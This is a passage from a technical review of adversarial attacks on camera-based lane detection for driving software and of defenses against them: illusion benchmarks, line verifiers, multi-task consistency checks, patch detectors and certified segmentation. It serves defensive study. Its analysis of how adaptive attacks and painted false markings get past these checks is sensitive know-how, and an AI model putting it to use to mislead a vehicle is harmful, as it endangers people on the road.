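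They tested the same four models on 100 one-second highway and road clips whose lane lines they had marked by hand. Without attack, all four models deviated from the centre by an average of 0.18 to 0.21 m, although their accuracy ranged from 78% for PolyLaneNet to 93%. Under attack, the average deviation grew to 0.38 m for PolyLaneNet, 0.48 m for SCNN, 0.58 m for UltraFast and 0.72 m for LaneATT. SCNN had the highest accuracy under attack, at 68%, compared with 59% for PolyLaneNet.

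Sato and Chen also calculated, for each model, the correlation between accuracy and deviation across the clips. In normal driving it lay between −0.57 and −0.65. Since a small deviation is good, this means that the car tended to stay closer to the centre in clips where the model was more accurate, so accuracy is a reasonable guide to how a given model drives on ordinary roads. Sato and Chen instead take the negative correlation as a sign that gains in accuracy may have made driving worse. Under attack the correlation weakened to between −0.27 and 0.08, so accuracy was almost no help in predicting where the car would go. This result supports their case for a new metric much better than the one from normal driving.

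Closed-loop simulation is too slow to run throughout training, so Sato and Chen added a cheaper substitute, the per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD). It uses the model's output for a single frame to take one steering step, then lets the simulated car steer back along the true lane centre for the remaining steps:

PSLD = (1 / T_p) · max_(1≤t≤T_p) |L̃_t − C_t|

L̃_t is the simulated position and T_p is the number of steps. A T_p of 10 worked best in normal driving, and 5 worked best under attack. The calculation requires no further camera frames because the simulation already has the true lane. PSLD correlated strongly with E2E-LD under attack (0.93 to 0.97) but less consistently in normal driving (0.38 to 0.93).

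The results under attack overstate how well PSLD can replace closed-loop simulation. Sato and Chen calculated PSLD on frames redrawn from the attacked car's displaced positions, which already required that simulation. On frames from an ordinary recording, PSLD would miss the part of the attack that builds up as the car turns. It could still improve adversarial training, because it penalizes a bend in the detected lane in proportion to its effect on the car and largely ignores errors that do not matter for steering.

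### Shadows, reflections and tyre marks

Roads contain misleading patterns even without an attacker, and a model that fails on these is unlikely to withstand a deliberate attack. *LanEvil* (2024), the first broad benchmark of such "environmental illusions", covers 14 types. On average, they lowered the accuracy of popular lane detection models by 5.37% and their F1 score by 10.70%. Shadows lowered accuracy the most, by 7.39%. In simulation, the illusions also caused openpilot and Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, to make wrong decisions.

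Zhang and colleagues published an enlarged version, LanEvil++, in July 2026. They built 94 road scenes in the CARLA driving simulator and rendered 90,292 images, 40,000 of them clean ones for training. The illusions fall into four groups:

- road damage: cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails;
- traffic obstruction: pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles that hide the lines;
- shadows of streetlights, fences, railings and wires;
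- reflections of sunlight, streetlights and vehicles.

Each type has five severity levels. Sunlight through a railing, for instance, leaves bright stripes on the road that look like lane lines. The shadow attack on openpilot is designed to produce the same effect.

Seven models lost an average of 5.27 percentage points in accuracy and 10.49 in F1 score. Shadows again caused the largest drop in accuracy (7.20 points), just ahead of reflections (6.95), but reflections caused the largest drop in F1 score (13.4 points, compared with 12.8 for shadows). Severity had a larger effect than either illusion, with accuracy falling by 2.51 points on the mildest images and 19.07 on the most severe. In a trial on one model, GANet, combining illusions in pairs raised the average loss only from 7.5 to 8.9 points.

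Of the seven models, SCNN lost the fewest points of accuracy (4.05), but it also had the lowest accuracy on clean images, 69%. LaneFormer, a more recent design, lost 5.29 points but still reached 85% with the illusions present, the highest of the seven, so a buyer would want LaneFormer despite its larger loss.

Accuracy scores were again a poor guide to driving performance. Road damage caused the smallest loss of accuracy, 2.59 points, but in simulated drives at up to 72 km/h it pushed openpilot more than 0.285 m off course in 92% of frames. In one scene with tyre marks, the car hit a wall. The comparison is rough because openpilot's own model was not among the seven, and each group had only two scenes with five runs each. A test with a small model car, which used LaneATT to steer at 0.2 metres a second on a tabletop road, gives clearer evidence. The car completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions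 and 9 of 40 with them, although illusions had lowered LaneATT's accuracy on the benchmark images by only about five points.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy called AAM++. For images on which the model does poorly, it maps the model's attention, meaning the areas that most influence the output. It compares the areas of high and low attention with the true lane lines, cuts out those that do not match, and pastes them into other training images, whose lane labels stay the same. The model learns from these images that a crack or a bright stripe can appear anywhere without being a lane.

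AAM++ improved the accuracy of LaneATT and UFLD (also called UltraFast) by 4.23% on average, compared with 1.24% for existing methods, including PGD adversarial training. The illusions had lowered the two models' accuracy by about 4.9 points, so AAM++ recovered much of the loss. Training with pasted-in real distractors apparently prepares a model for such scenes better than training with optimized noise. The gain is again in accuracy, though, and measuring how much straighter the car drives would require closed-loop tests with the retrained model.

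None of these illusions is an adaptive attack, because the 14 types stay the same after a developer retrains the model. An attacker would look for the stripe width, position or spacing that still misleads the retrained model. MohajerAnsari, Domeke and colleagues (2024) search for shadows in this way in *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, without access to the model's internal workings. A benchmark average also describes typical conditions, but an attacker needs only one pattern that works on one stretch of road. Illusions lowered LaneATT's accuracy from 79% to 74% on the LanEvil++ images, while the optimized patch lowered it from 94% to 51% on TuSimple's.

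## Second checks on the lines a camera model reports

A carmaker can also leave the lane detection model unchanged and add a second, smaller network that checks each line the model reports. Xu and colleagues designed such a verifier on the premise that checking a line is easier than finding one. The verifier only has to decide whether a given curve follows a real lane line, while the detection model has to find an unknown number of lines in a constantly changing scene. Developers can train and update the verifier separately from the detection model.

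### Straightening the line

The same lane line can slant or curve in countless ways in a camera image. The verifier's software removes this variety in three steps:

1. It fits a cubic polynomial to the points of the reported line.
2. At each pixel along the curve, it calculates the slope and cuts out a short row of pixels, centred on the curve and angled to match the slope.
3. It turns all the rows level and stacks them into a strip of 128 by 40 pixels.

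A real line appears as a straight stripe down the middle of the strip. If the reported curve departs from the painted line, the stripe drifts to the side or disappears.

A three-layer network then classifies the strip as real or fake. The first two layers are convolutional, which means they respond to local patterns, and the third combines the results. The convolutional layers are essential, because a purely linear version missed 88 to 97% of fake lines. For training, Xu and colleagues took real lines from the labels of the TuSimple images and generated fakes that start on a real line and veer away from it with distance. They also used adversarial training and penalized a missed fake more heavily than a false alarm. The check takes about 3 milliseconds and slowed their system from 29.8 to 27 frames a second.

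### Results with LaneNet

Xu and colleagues tested the verifier on TuSimple images with LaneNet, a segmentation model. Their full-image attack could change every pixel, including those in the sky, by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. An attacker who can only alter the road could not do this. Their patch attacks could change the pixels in a small square by any amount. One square had a fixed size in the image, like a sticker on the lens. The other represented a patch about 0.9 m wide on the road, so it shrank with distance.

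| Attack | Real lines flagged | Fake lines missed | Fake lines missed with 1% of real lines flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, not adaptive | 4.0% | 3.9% | 16.0% |
| Full image, adaptive | 4.3% | 9.8% | 49.6% |
| Fixed patch, not adaptive | 3.9% | 0.5% | not reported |
| Fixed patch, adaptive | 4.2% | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Road patch, not adaptive | 5.3% | 1.7% | not reported |
| Road patch, adaptive | 4.5% | 2.3% | 9.9% |

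The false alarm rates in the last column matter most for driving, and even 1% is too high. The rates are per lane line, so checking both lines of the car's own lane in every frame would produce about 1,440 false alarms an hour at 1%. If the software drops each flagged line, a false alarm can itself move the car. Sato and Chen point out that when a model misses one of the car's own lane lines but finds the next line over, the steering software may treat that line as the edge of the lane, causing the car to drift towards it.

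The low miss rates in the patch tests are weak evidence that the verifier would catch the lines a patch actually produces. Xu and colleagues measured an attack's success by dividing the area shared by the detected and intended lines by the total area covered by either. This overlap was 0.72 for the full-image attack, but only 0.21 for the fixed patch and 0.08 for the road patch, because the patches changed LaneNet's output only near the patches themselves. In the patch tests, they still gave the verifier the curve the attacker had aimed for, not one fitted to LaneNet's output. Most of such a curve probably crosses bare asphalt, which makes it easy to reject.

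A dirty road patch is also far larger than these squares. It is 24 to 36 m long, so the attacker can alter the road surface along much of the false line. The full-image results are therefore probably the better guide to this attack.

### An adaptive attack in two stages

Gradients cannot pass through the straightening step, so Xu and colleagues attacked the two networks one after the other. The first stage alters the image until LaneNet reports the intended line. The second alters the straightened strip until the verifier accepts it, then copies the changed pixels back into the image, with nothing to preserve the first stage's effect on LaneNet.

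When they repeated the two stages up to four times, the share of missed fakes fell from 9.8% to 4.4%. They suggest that each repeat of the first stage undid some of the second stage's work. But an attacker can keep the best result from all the rounds, so more rounds should not make an attack weaker. The drop therefore suggests that the attack was poorly optimized. They list a differentiable version as future work.

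A joint attack would search for one pattern that fools both networks. The straightening step is a weak obstacle because the attacker chooses the false line in advance, and for a fixed curve the step only rearranges pixels. One detector that Carlini and Wagner studied went from catching nearly every attack to catching none once they included the detector in the attack's optimization. The 9.8% is therefore best read as a minimum for an attacker who can edit the image directly.

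An attacker on the road faces a harder task, because one printed pattern has to work against both networks from every position over about 18 frames. Xu and colleagues used still images without steering, so their test does not show how much harder. They also counted the lines the verifier missed without measuring where the car would have gone by following them. Two verifiers could have the same miss rate, but one that misses only slightly bent lines is much safer than one that misses sharp bends.

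The full-image attack removed all the real lines from LaneNet's output, so no lines remain to steer by after the verifier discards the fake ones. Xu and colleagues leave open what the safest response is.

### Is checking really easier?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason to doubt the verifier's premise. Suppose a system answers correctly on a clean image, and either answers correctly or raises an alarm on every altered image within a distance ε of it. Given an attacked image at most ε/2 from the clean one, a program could search all images within ε/2 of the attacked image for one that the system answers without raising an alarm. The search will succeed because the clean image is among them. Any image it finds is within ε of the clean one, so the system's answer for it must be correct.

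A detector that is robust to changes of a given size can thus be turned into a model that is robust to changes half that size, although the search this requires would take far too long in practice. Tramèr proves this for image classifiers, but the argument also holds when the output is a set of lane lines. He applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known.

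Checking may still be easier on ordinary images, where a three-layer network does well. But the theorem concerns the worst case, which is what an attacker looks for.

### Why false markings pass

None of the attacks on the verifier used a painted line. An image strip cut along a painted false line would show a clean stripe down the middle, like the real lines in the training data, so the verifier would most likely accept it. Developers could add painted fakes to the training data, but the network would then be training on nearly identical strips with opposite labels. A sticker as thin as the one-centimetre one used by Jing and colleagues might look different enough to reject, at least close to the car.

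Straightening the line into a strip also discards the best evidence against a false marking, which is how sharply the line bends and whether it runs parallel to the other side of the lane. A defense that checks the strip's appearance therefore needs a separate check on the line's original geometry.

Shadows and reflections that look like lane lines can cause the same problem without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues note that American and British crash records list both as contributing factors.

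### Comparing several perception tasks

Driving software usually extracts more than lane lines from each frame. It may also locate vehicles, outline objects and estimate distances, and these outputs should agree. An attack optimized against one task may make its output contradict the others, and software can detect that contradiction without examples of attacks.

Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, detected attacks by comparing edges. Their network estimates the depth of every pixel and assigns it to a class such as road or car. The edge of a car should appear at the same place in the image, the depth map and the class map. Their detector compares the three in pairs and raises an alarm if at least two pairs match poorly. With the false alarm rate set to 5% of frames, it caught 71% of medium-strength PGD attacks on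 one set of driving images and all of them on another. It caught far fewer weak attacks, and Klingner and colleagues expect it to struggle with changes confined to part of the image. It also suits lane lines poorly, because paint on a flat road has no edge in depth, whether the line is real or false.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, sought to catch local changes too. They compared object detection, which draws a labelled box around each object, with instance segmentation, which traces each object's outline. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently, for instance by 50%. If the first model finds N_det objects, the second finds N_seg, and M of them match, the consistency score simplifies to

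C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and the detector flags any image whose score falls below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked image scores as less consistent than a random clean one. When the attack targeted one model of the pair, every pair had an AUC above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%.

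They also tested adaptive attackers. For one pair of models, the average consistency score was 0.91 on clean images and at most 0.10 when the attack targeted a single model. Attacking both models together raised the score to 0.34, and also rewarding agreement between their outputs raised it to 0.52. When the attack weighted agreement most heavily, the AUC was still 0.95.

A detector with an AUC of 0.95 can still be a poor alarm. The lane verifier had an AUC of 0.971 under the adaptive full-image attack, yet it missed half the fakes when it flagged 1% of real lines. The attacks in Chen and colleagues' test were also unusually destructive and reduced both models' accuracy almost to zero, whereas an attacker who wants to move a car needs only one convincing error. If both models correctly find the same 20 objects and an attack adds one false object to one output, the score is 40/41, or 0.98,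 above the average for clean images. A lane version would therefore have to compare individual lines rather than whole images.

The only physical test used a printed stop sign optimized only against the object detection model. As a test car approached, that model missed the sign at 25 and 20 m, while the segmentation model still detected it. The defense caught the mismatch but only logged an alert, so the test did not show how the car would respond.

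Neither study covered lane lines. A lane version is technically feasible, since *RMT-PPAD* (2025) describes a single network that finds objects, drivable road and lane lines on BDD100K images. Software could flag a lane line that leaves the drivable area. But a false line leading into the next lane stays on drivable asphalt, so the check would need to distinguish the car's own lane from the rest of the road. Such checks also need the separate outputs. Sahu and colleagues point out that end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns camera images into driving decisions, do not provide these outputs.

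### How independent are two checks on one image?

If two checks each miss a share p of attacks, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With p at 10% and no correlation, both miss 1% of attacks. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so the second check removes less than half of what the first let through.

Object-recognition networks make strongly correlated errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that different convolutional networks agreed more closely on which images they got wrong than different people did. Changing the training data may reduce shared errors more than changing the network's design. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), two copies of one network trained on different data shared fewer errors than two different networks trained on the same data. LaneNet and its verifier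 were both trained on TuSimple, and Xu and colleagues suggest trying a separate dataset. But LaneNet and the verifier perform different tasks, so their errors may overlap less than those of two object classifiers.

Tasks are more directly linked when they share parts of a network. *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined a network whose tasks share an encoder, the part that extracts features from the image, and found that an attack on one task also affected the others. Chen and colleagues found that such side effects can make an alarm more reliable. Their best pairs of models had similar designs, because an attack on one also disrupted the other in a different way, which made their outputs disagree.

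Similarity between the two models is a drawback when the car needs a replacement for the corrupted output. An attack on one object detection model cut the accuracy of a similarly built segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5 points, but that of a differently built one only from 21.0 to 9.4. A developer who wants the second model to keep the car in its lane after an alarm should therefore choose a different design, even if it is slightly worse at detecting attacks.

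No choice of network solves the problem of false lines painted to look real, because even two models with entirely independent errors should both report them.

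## Patch detectors and certified guarantees for road segmentation

Two other kinds of defense deal with the patch itself, whereas the checks described so far judge the network's output. Patch detectors locate the patch, usually so that software can black it out. Certified defenses, which do not need to locate it, process several partly hidden copies of the image and combine the results so that no patch below a given size can change the outcome. The versions closest to lane keeping protect semantic segmentation.

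Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as road, car or lane line. It suits roads because drivable areas have irregular outlines, and lane lines curve, fork and end. A network that labels pixels does not need the number or shape of lane lines to be set in advance. Software then groups the lane-line pixels and fits a curve to each group.

### Why a patch should cause strong activations

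Some detectors search the image for the patch. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) assumes that patches are highly textured and look unlike natural images. This assumption is doubtful for the dirty road patch, which has to look like stains on asphalt.

Other detectors look inside the network, at its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Rossolini (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis, argues that a patch has to make these numbers unusually large. Let h be the list of activations from which the last layer decides the class of one pixel, and let the patch change it to h + ĥ. If w_y holds the last layer's weights for the correct class and w_a those for the attacker's class, the label changes when

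(w_a − w_y) · (h + ĥ) > 0

If ĥ points in the same direction as w_a − w_y, this becomes

‖ĥ‖ > α‖h‖

where α is the negative cosine of the angle between h and w_a − w_y. For a confident correct prediction, α is close to 1, so the patch has to add a signal about as strong as the one the scene itself produces. The influence of a patch also weakens with distance, so changing the labels of distant pixels takes a stronger signal still.

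The inequality shows that the change must be large, but not that the result must be abnormal. If the patch adds a signal twice as strong as the original and opposite to it, the sum has the original strength but indicates the wrong class. The evidence that patches cause unusually strong activations is therefore mainly experimental.

Two of the argument's assumptions also fit road patches only partly. Rossolini assumes a universal patch, one that works in many different scenes, whereas an attacker makes a dirty road patch for one known road. That patch is still somewhat universal, because it has to work from many positions as the car approaches. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that noise tailored to a single image does not carry over to other angles and lighting. The argument also assumes that the patch's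 influence has to travel far, but a road patch lies right beside the lane lines or under them.

### Detecting and masking the patch

*On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) presents a fast detector for driving scenes. It takes the activations of one layer, keeps the strongest at each position in the image, and rescales them using averages from 1,000 clean images. It then discards every value below the 99.9th percentile of clean values, adds up the rest, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

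The thesis reports tests of the detector on Cityscapes, a collection of street images taken from a car. For one network, BiSeNet, a range of thresholds separated all the attacked images from the clean ones. The detector added little to the network's running time, while an earlier detector of the same type added 20 to 50%.

A printed patch was harder to detect because printing weakens the activations, so Rossolini lowered the threshold until the detector flagged 1% of clean calibration images, which amounts to 720 false alarms an hour. The detector then flagged two of five frames showing a printed patch in a real street. In the three it missed, the patch had changed fewer than 15% of the labels outside its own area, which the thesis treats as a weak effect. That effect could still be severe for lane keeping, because two solid lane lines between 5 and 50 m ahead cover only about 0.6% of the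 picture from a camera 1.2 m above the road with a 60° horizontal view and a 4:3 image.

Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, went on to mask the patch. Their method, Z-Mask, combines activations from two sets of layers. Early layers show precisely where activations are strong but also respond to harmless objects. Later layers distinguish patches from harmless objects better but locate them less precisely. Z-Mask averages activations over windows of decreasing size to filter out isolated strong values, then blacks out the region that stands out in both sets.

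Z-Mask was tested on Cityscapes with three segmentation networks. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions of each class by the area covered by either, then averages the results over the classes. A perfect score is 1. The largest patch covered 8.6% of the image.

| Network | No patch, no defense | Patch, no defense | Patch, Z-Mask | Random pattern, no defense | Random pattern, Z-Mask |
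|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNet | 0.687 | 0.220 | 0.621 | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| DDRNet | 0.778 | 0.532 | 0.691 | 0.761 | 0.731 |
| ICNet | 0.785 | 0.430 | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.768 |

On images without a patch, Z-Mask lowered the score by at most 0.003. It detected every ordinary patch in this test, as did both older detectors. On photographs of printed patches, it reached an AUC of 0.986 with one object detection model and 0.987 with another. But the clean photographs came from a different collection, so some of this accuracy may reflect differences between the two collections.

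Rossolini also tested the fast detector against an adaptive attack, optimizing patches both to cause damage and to keep activations weak, and varying the weight on damage from 0 to 1. At a fixed threshold, the detector reliably caught only patches with a damage weight of 0.8 or more, but the patches that escaped did less harm. Rossolini and colleagues tested Z-Mask against two adaptive attacks, one that corrupted the mask and another that suppressed the alarm. Neither lowered DDRNet's score more than ordinary patches had, and patches that always escaped detection had practically no effect on the score.

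These results support the premise, but the score is an average over the whole image. An attacker needs to change well under 1% of the pixels to move a lane line, so a patch could do this while barely affecting the average. A lane-specific test would optimize the patch to bend the fitted line while keeping activations low. *Saliuitl* (2025), a newer patch defense, reports robustness to adaptive attacks, but it was tested on object detection and image classification, so the same question remains open.

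Like the line verifier, an activation-based detector is unlikely to catch a false marking, because a convincing painted line should cause the same activations as a real one.

### Demasked smoothing

A certified defense covers every pattern an attacker could print, including patterns designed to defeat it, as long as the patch stays within the stated size. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, proposed what they believe to be the first such defense for segmentation. Their method, demasked smoothing, works with any existing segmentation network. In its stronger form, called certified recovery, it has five steps:

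1. Divide the image into vertical columns as wide as the largest patch allowed for.
2. Make five copies. The first shows only columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and the rest of each copy is hidden.
3. Fill in the hidden parts with an inpainting network, which guesses missing areas from visible ones.
4. Run the segmentation network on each completed copy.
5. Give each pixel the label that the most copies agree on.

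A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it can influence at most two of the five copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel when there is no patch, at least three will still give the same label after an attack, and three votes beat two. Such a pixel is certified. In general, if a patch can influence at most T of K copies, the guarantee requires

K ≥ 2T + 1

Defending against N separate patches requires K ≥ 2NT + 1. With T = 2, two patches require nine copies, each showing only about a ninth of the image. Pixels on which the copies disagree have no guarantee, though they are not necessarily vulnerable.

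Certified detection is weaker. The software outputs the original segmentation and compares it with segmentations of copies of the image, each with a different strip masked and filled in. The strips overlap enough for at least one to hide the whole patch. A pixel triggers an alert if its label in any copy differs from the original. To avoid an alert, the attacker has to leave the pixel with the label it has in the copy that hides the patch.

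Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on two collections of everyday photographs, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, with the column masks giving the best results:

| Images and network | Guarantee | Patch, share of image | Pixels certified and correct | mIoU without attack | Correct pixels with false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, BEiT-B | Detection | 1% | 64% | 0.53, unchanged | 20% |
| ADE20K, BEiT-B | Recovery | 0.5% | 46% | 0.25, down from 0.53 | does not apply |
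| COCO-Stuff, PSPNet | Detection | 1% | 47% | 0.38, unchanged | 21% |
| COCO-Stuff, PSPNet | Recovery | 0.5% | 30% | 0.22, down from 0.38 | does not apply |

Recovery roughly halved the network's score even without an attack. Large classes such as road, sky and building did better than small ones, which would include lane lines. With BEiT-B, certified detection covered an average of 57% of the area of large classes and 33% across all classes, while recovery covered 41% and 13%.

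These percentages describe clean images, but a car may receive an image that already contains a patch. Yatsura and colleagues show that software can check the recovery guarantee on the image it receives, but checking the detection guarantee would also require the clean version. To estimate how often recovery would succeed on attacked images, they certified clean images against two patches at once. With each patch covering 0.1% of the image, they certified 42% of ADE20K pixels.

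The method is also slow. Certifying 2,000 images on five data-centre graphics cards took about 1.2 hours for recovery (2.2 seconds per image) and 2 hours for detection (3.6 seconds per image), while camera frames are 0.05 seconds apart.

### Certificates published in 2025 and 2026

The main advance in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) is speed. The network is built so that its output can change by at most a fixed multiple L of the change in its input. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin M at some pixel, no input change smaller than M / (√2·L) can alter that pixel's label. The calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds for a 1024 by 1024 pixel Cityscapes image.

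However, this guarantee holds only for changes up to a set total size, calculated as the square root of the summed squared changes in all pixel values. This suits faint changes across the image. A road patch visibly changes a large area, so the limit would have to be very high to include it, and few pixels would probably remain certified.

Other recent work certifies robustness to patches for models that do not label pixels. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, extend certificates to networks that list several objects in an image by treating each object as a separate yes-or-no question. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, certify detection for some images that earlier methods excluded because predictions on the masked copies differed. *MRCert* (2026) addresses images that already contain a patch,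 as a car would encounter. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for masking, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. Demasked smoothing still appears to be the main patch certificate for segmentation.

### How large a road patch looks to the camera

Demasked smoothing requires an upper limit on the patch's size in the image, and a patch on the road grows as the car approaches. Suppose a patch of width w stretches from distance a to distance b on a flat road, and the camera is at height z. With the same 60° view and 4:3 image as before, the patch covers this share of the image:

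½ · w · z · (1/a² − 1/b²)

where all lengths are in metres. The table applies the formula to the largest dirty road patch, 5.4 m wide and 36 m long, and a camera 1.2 m above the road.

| Distance to near edge | Share of image area | Share of image width | Share of image height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.15% | 12% | 2% |
| 20 m | 0.7% | 23% | 4% |
| 10 m | 3.1% | 47% | 11% |
| 5 m | 13% | 94% | 24% |

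A patch as wide as a 3.6 m lane would cover two-thirds of these areas. The patch may fill a larger share of the model's input than the table shows, because lane-keeping software often crops the frame.

The 5.4 m patch fills more than 0.5% of the image, the size used in the main recovery test, once the car is within about 23 m. Within 17 m, it fills more than the 1% used in the detection test. Yatsura and colleagues also tested larger patches on 200 images. Detection held up well for patches up to 5% of the image, which the road patch exceeds within 8 m. Recovery deteriorated slowly up to 2%, which the road patch exceeds within 12 m. At 72 km/h, the car covers the last 8 m in 0.4 seconds, then drives over the patch for another 1.8 seconds. The patch fills about a third of the frame when the car reaches it. The certified sizes therefore cover much of the approach, but not the period when the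 patch is largest.

The patch's shape makes the comparison worse. A camera sees the road at a low angle, so the patch looks wide and short. The five-copy scheme needs at least five columns, so the patch must be narrower than a quarter of the image. The road patch passes that limit at about 19 m. Horizontal strips would suit its shape better, since it takes up only 11% of the image height at 10 m. But in the recovery test on ADE20K, horizontal strips certified only 32% of pixels, compared with 46% for columns, and the mIoU without attack fell to 0.16. Yatsura and colleagues attribute the advantage of columns to the horizon in most photographs, because a vertical strip crosses most of the background, from ground to sky, and gives the inpainting network more information.

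### From certified pixels to a lane curve

Even a high share of certified pixels does not guarantee a safe lane. Suppose 20 points, 2 m apart, represent a lane line and 18 of them are certified. If an attack moves the two farthest points sideways by 1 m, a straight line fitted by least squares turns by about 0.8°. If the same happens to both lane lines, a car following them at 72 km/h drifts sideways by about 27 cm every second. The error grows in proportion to the shift, so moving the two points by a lane width of 3.6 m turns the line by 2.8°. A cubic curve would follow the displaced points more closely.

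The attacker can also add false points. A certified lane-line pixel cannot disappear, but any uncertified road pixel might become a lane-line pixel, and Yatsura and colleagues could not give a useful upper limit on such false positives. A fully certified real line could appear beside a complete false one, and the software would have to choose between them.

A certificate for lane keeping would instead limit how far the desired path can move. Software would have to find the combination of labels for the uncertified pixels that shifts the fitted path the most. Massena and colleagues do something similar for simpler measures, ranking pixels by how large a change each label can withstand and then counting how many labels an attacker could alter within a total limit. This gives the worst possible accuracy for the whole image. Extending the idea to a fitted curve would be harder, because a pixel's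 effect on the curve depends on its position. A fitting method that ignores outlying points would help, since a few false pixels could then move the curve less.

### When real lines cross the patch

Masking a road patch also removes evidence that the car needs. The dirty road patch is wider than the lane, so a detector that masks the whole patch removes up to 36 m of both lane lines. The Z-Mask scores do not measure this loss because they exclude the pixels under the patch. That exclusion makes sense for a sign or billboard beside the road, but the pixels under a road patch include the lane.

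Inpainting can restore the lines if enough of them remains visible. When the patch begins 10 m ahead, the lines between the car and the patch are still visible, and the network can extend them. Beyond the patch's far edge, at 46 m, the rest of the road takes up only about 3% of the image height. Once the car reaches the patch, most of the nearby lines are hidden too, and the software has to rely on earlier frames or another source. The network also produces only a plausible continuation, so if the road bends or the lane splits under the mask, it may draw a convincing line in the wrong place.

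Certification depends heavily on the quality of this guess. On 200 ADE20K images, Yatsura and colleagues found that leaving the hidden areas black reduced the share of pixels certified for detection from 63% to 21%. Using a weaker inpainting network reduced the share certified for recovery from 47% to 32%.

Masking has one advantage over the other single-image defenses. It treats an optimized pattern and a false marking alike, because its guarantee does not depend on what the patch shows. Suppose a false line begins 10 m ahead and is 36 m long. A horizontal strip covering 11% of the image height would hide all of it, and the inpainting network would probably fill the gap with plain road. A continuous real line would extend below the strip, so the network could restore it. The comparison would then flag the false line but not the real one. However, it would also flag an isolated real dash,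 and it would miss the false line once the car reached it, because the line would then run to the bottom of the image like a real one. Nobody appears to have tested demasked smoothing on lane markings, so these predictions are based only on its design.

### Repairs, tar seams and shadows

None of these studies measured false alarms on repaired or shadowed roads. The fast detector was calibrated on Cityscapes images of ordinary city streets, which probably included some repairs and shadows, so it would treat common ones as normal. With a stricter threshold than the one for printed patches, it flagged none of 1,000 clean images, but Rossolini had used those same images to set the threshold. Even if the images had been new, the result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 215 flagged frames an hour.

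The random patterns in the Z-Mask test are the closest available substitute for an unusual but harmless road surface. With such a pattern in the image, Z-Mask lowered DDRNet's score from 0.761 to 0.731, which suggests it sometimes hid harmless areas. It raised ICNet's score, so the effect depends on the network. But random noise doesn't look much like a tar seam, and a proper test would use long recordings of repaired and cracked roads.

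Demasked smoothing raises alerts on about a fifth of correctly labelled pixels in ordinary photographs, so almost every frame would contain false alerts. A planner might treat those areas as uncertain, but it could not hand control to the driver whenever one appears.

A patch detector that triggers a response from the car needs a very low false alarm rate. If a car travelling at 72 km/h passes one conspicuous repair per kilometre (an illustrative figure), it passes 7,200 repairs in 100 hours. A limit of one false alarm in that time allows the detector to flag at most one of them.

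## Geometric plausibility checks and tracking filters

A well-painted false marking can pass an appearance check because it is real paint on asphalt, but its shape or position may still be impossible for a real lane. Engineers build roads to published limits on curvature and width, and roads stay still as the car moves. Software can therefore test whether a reported lane fits these limits and whether it shifts in the camera's view as it should given the car's motion. Besides the lane curves, these tests need only the car's speed and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning), which onboard sensors already measure.

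### Describing a lane with five numbers

Lane-keeping software can describe the lane ahead with five quantities:

- the lateral offset y₀, which is the sideways distance between the car and the lane centre;
- the heading φ, which is the angle between the car's direction and the lane's;
- the curvature κ₀ at the car, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend;
- the curvature change c, which is how much the curvature grows with each metre of road;
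- the lane width w.

Road builders join straights to bends with clothoids, curves whose curvature changes evenly with distance:

κ(s) = κ₀ + c·s

On gentle bends, the distance s along the road is almost the same as the distance x straight ahead. Integrating twice then gives a cubic for the lane centre:

y(x) = y₀ + φx + ½κ₀x² + ⅙cx³

The lane lines lie half a lane width to either side of the centerline y(x), at y(x) ± w/2. *K-SMPC* (2023), a paper on steering control, notes that the offset and heading depend on the car's motion because they describe the car relative to the lane. Curvature and width are properties of the road, so its builders have already limited them.

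### Limits set by road design

Engineers choose a design speed for each road, and the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) notes that this speed determines the minimum curve radius. A car in a bend needs a sideways force, which comes from tyre friction and from the banking of the road. A formula used by Main Roads Western Australia can be rearranged to give the radius R in metres:

R = V² / (127 · (e + f))

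V is the speed in km/h, e the banking (height gained per metre of road width) and f the friction factor. For British motorways and trunk roads, Highways England's *CD 109 Highway link design* (2020) sets these radii:

| Design speed | Desirable minimum | One step below | Two steps below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 1,020 m | 720 m | 510 m |
| 100 km/h | 720 m | 510 m | 360 m |
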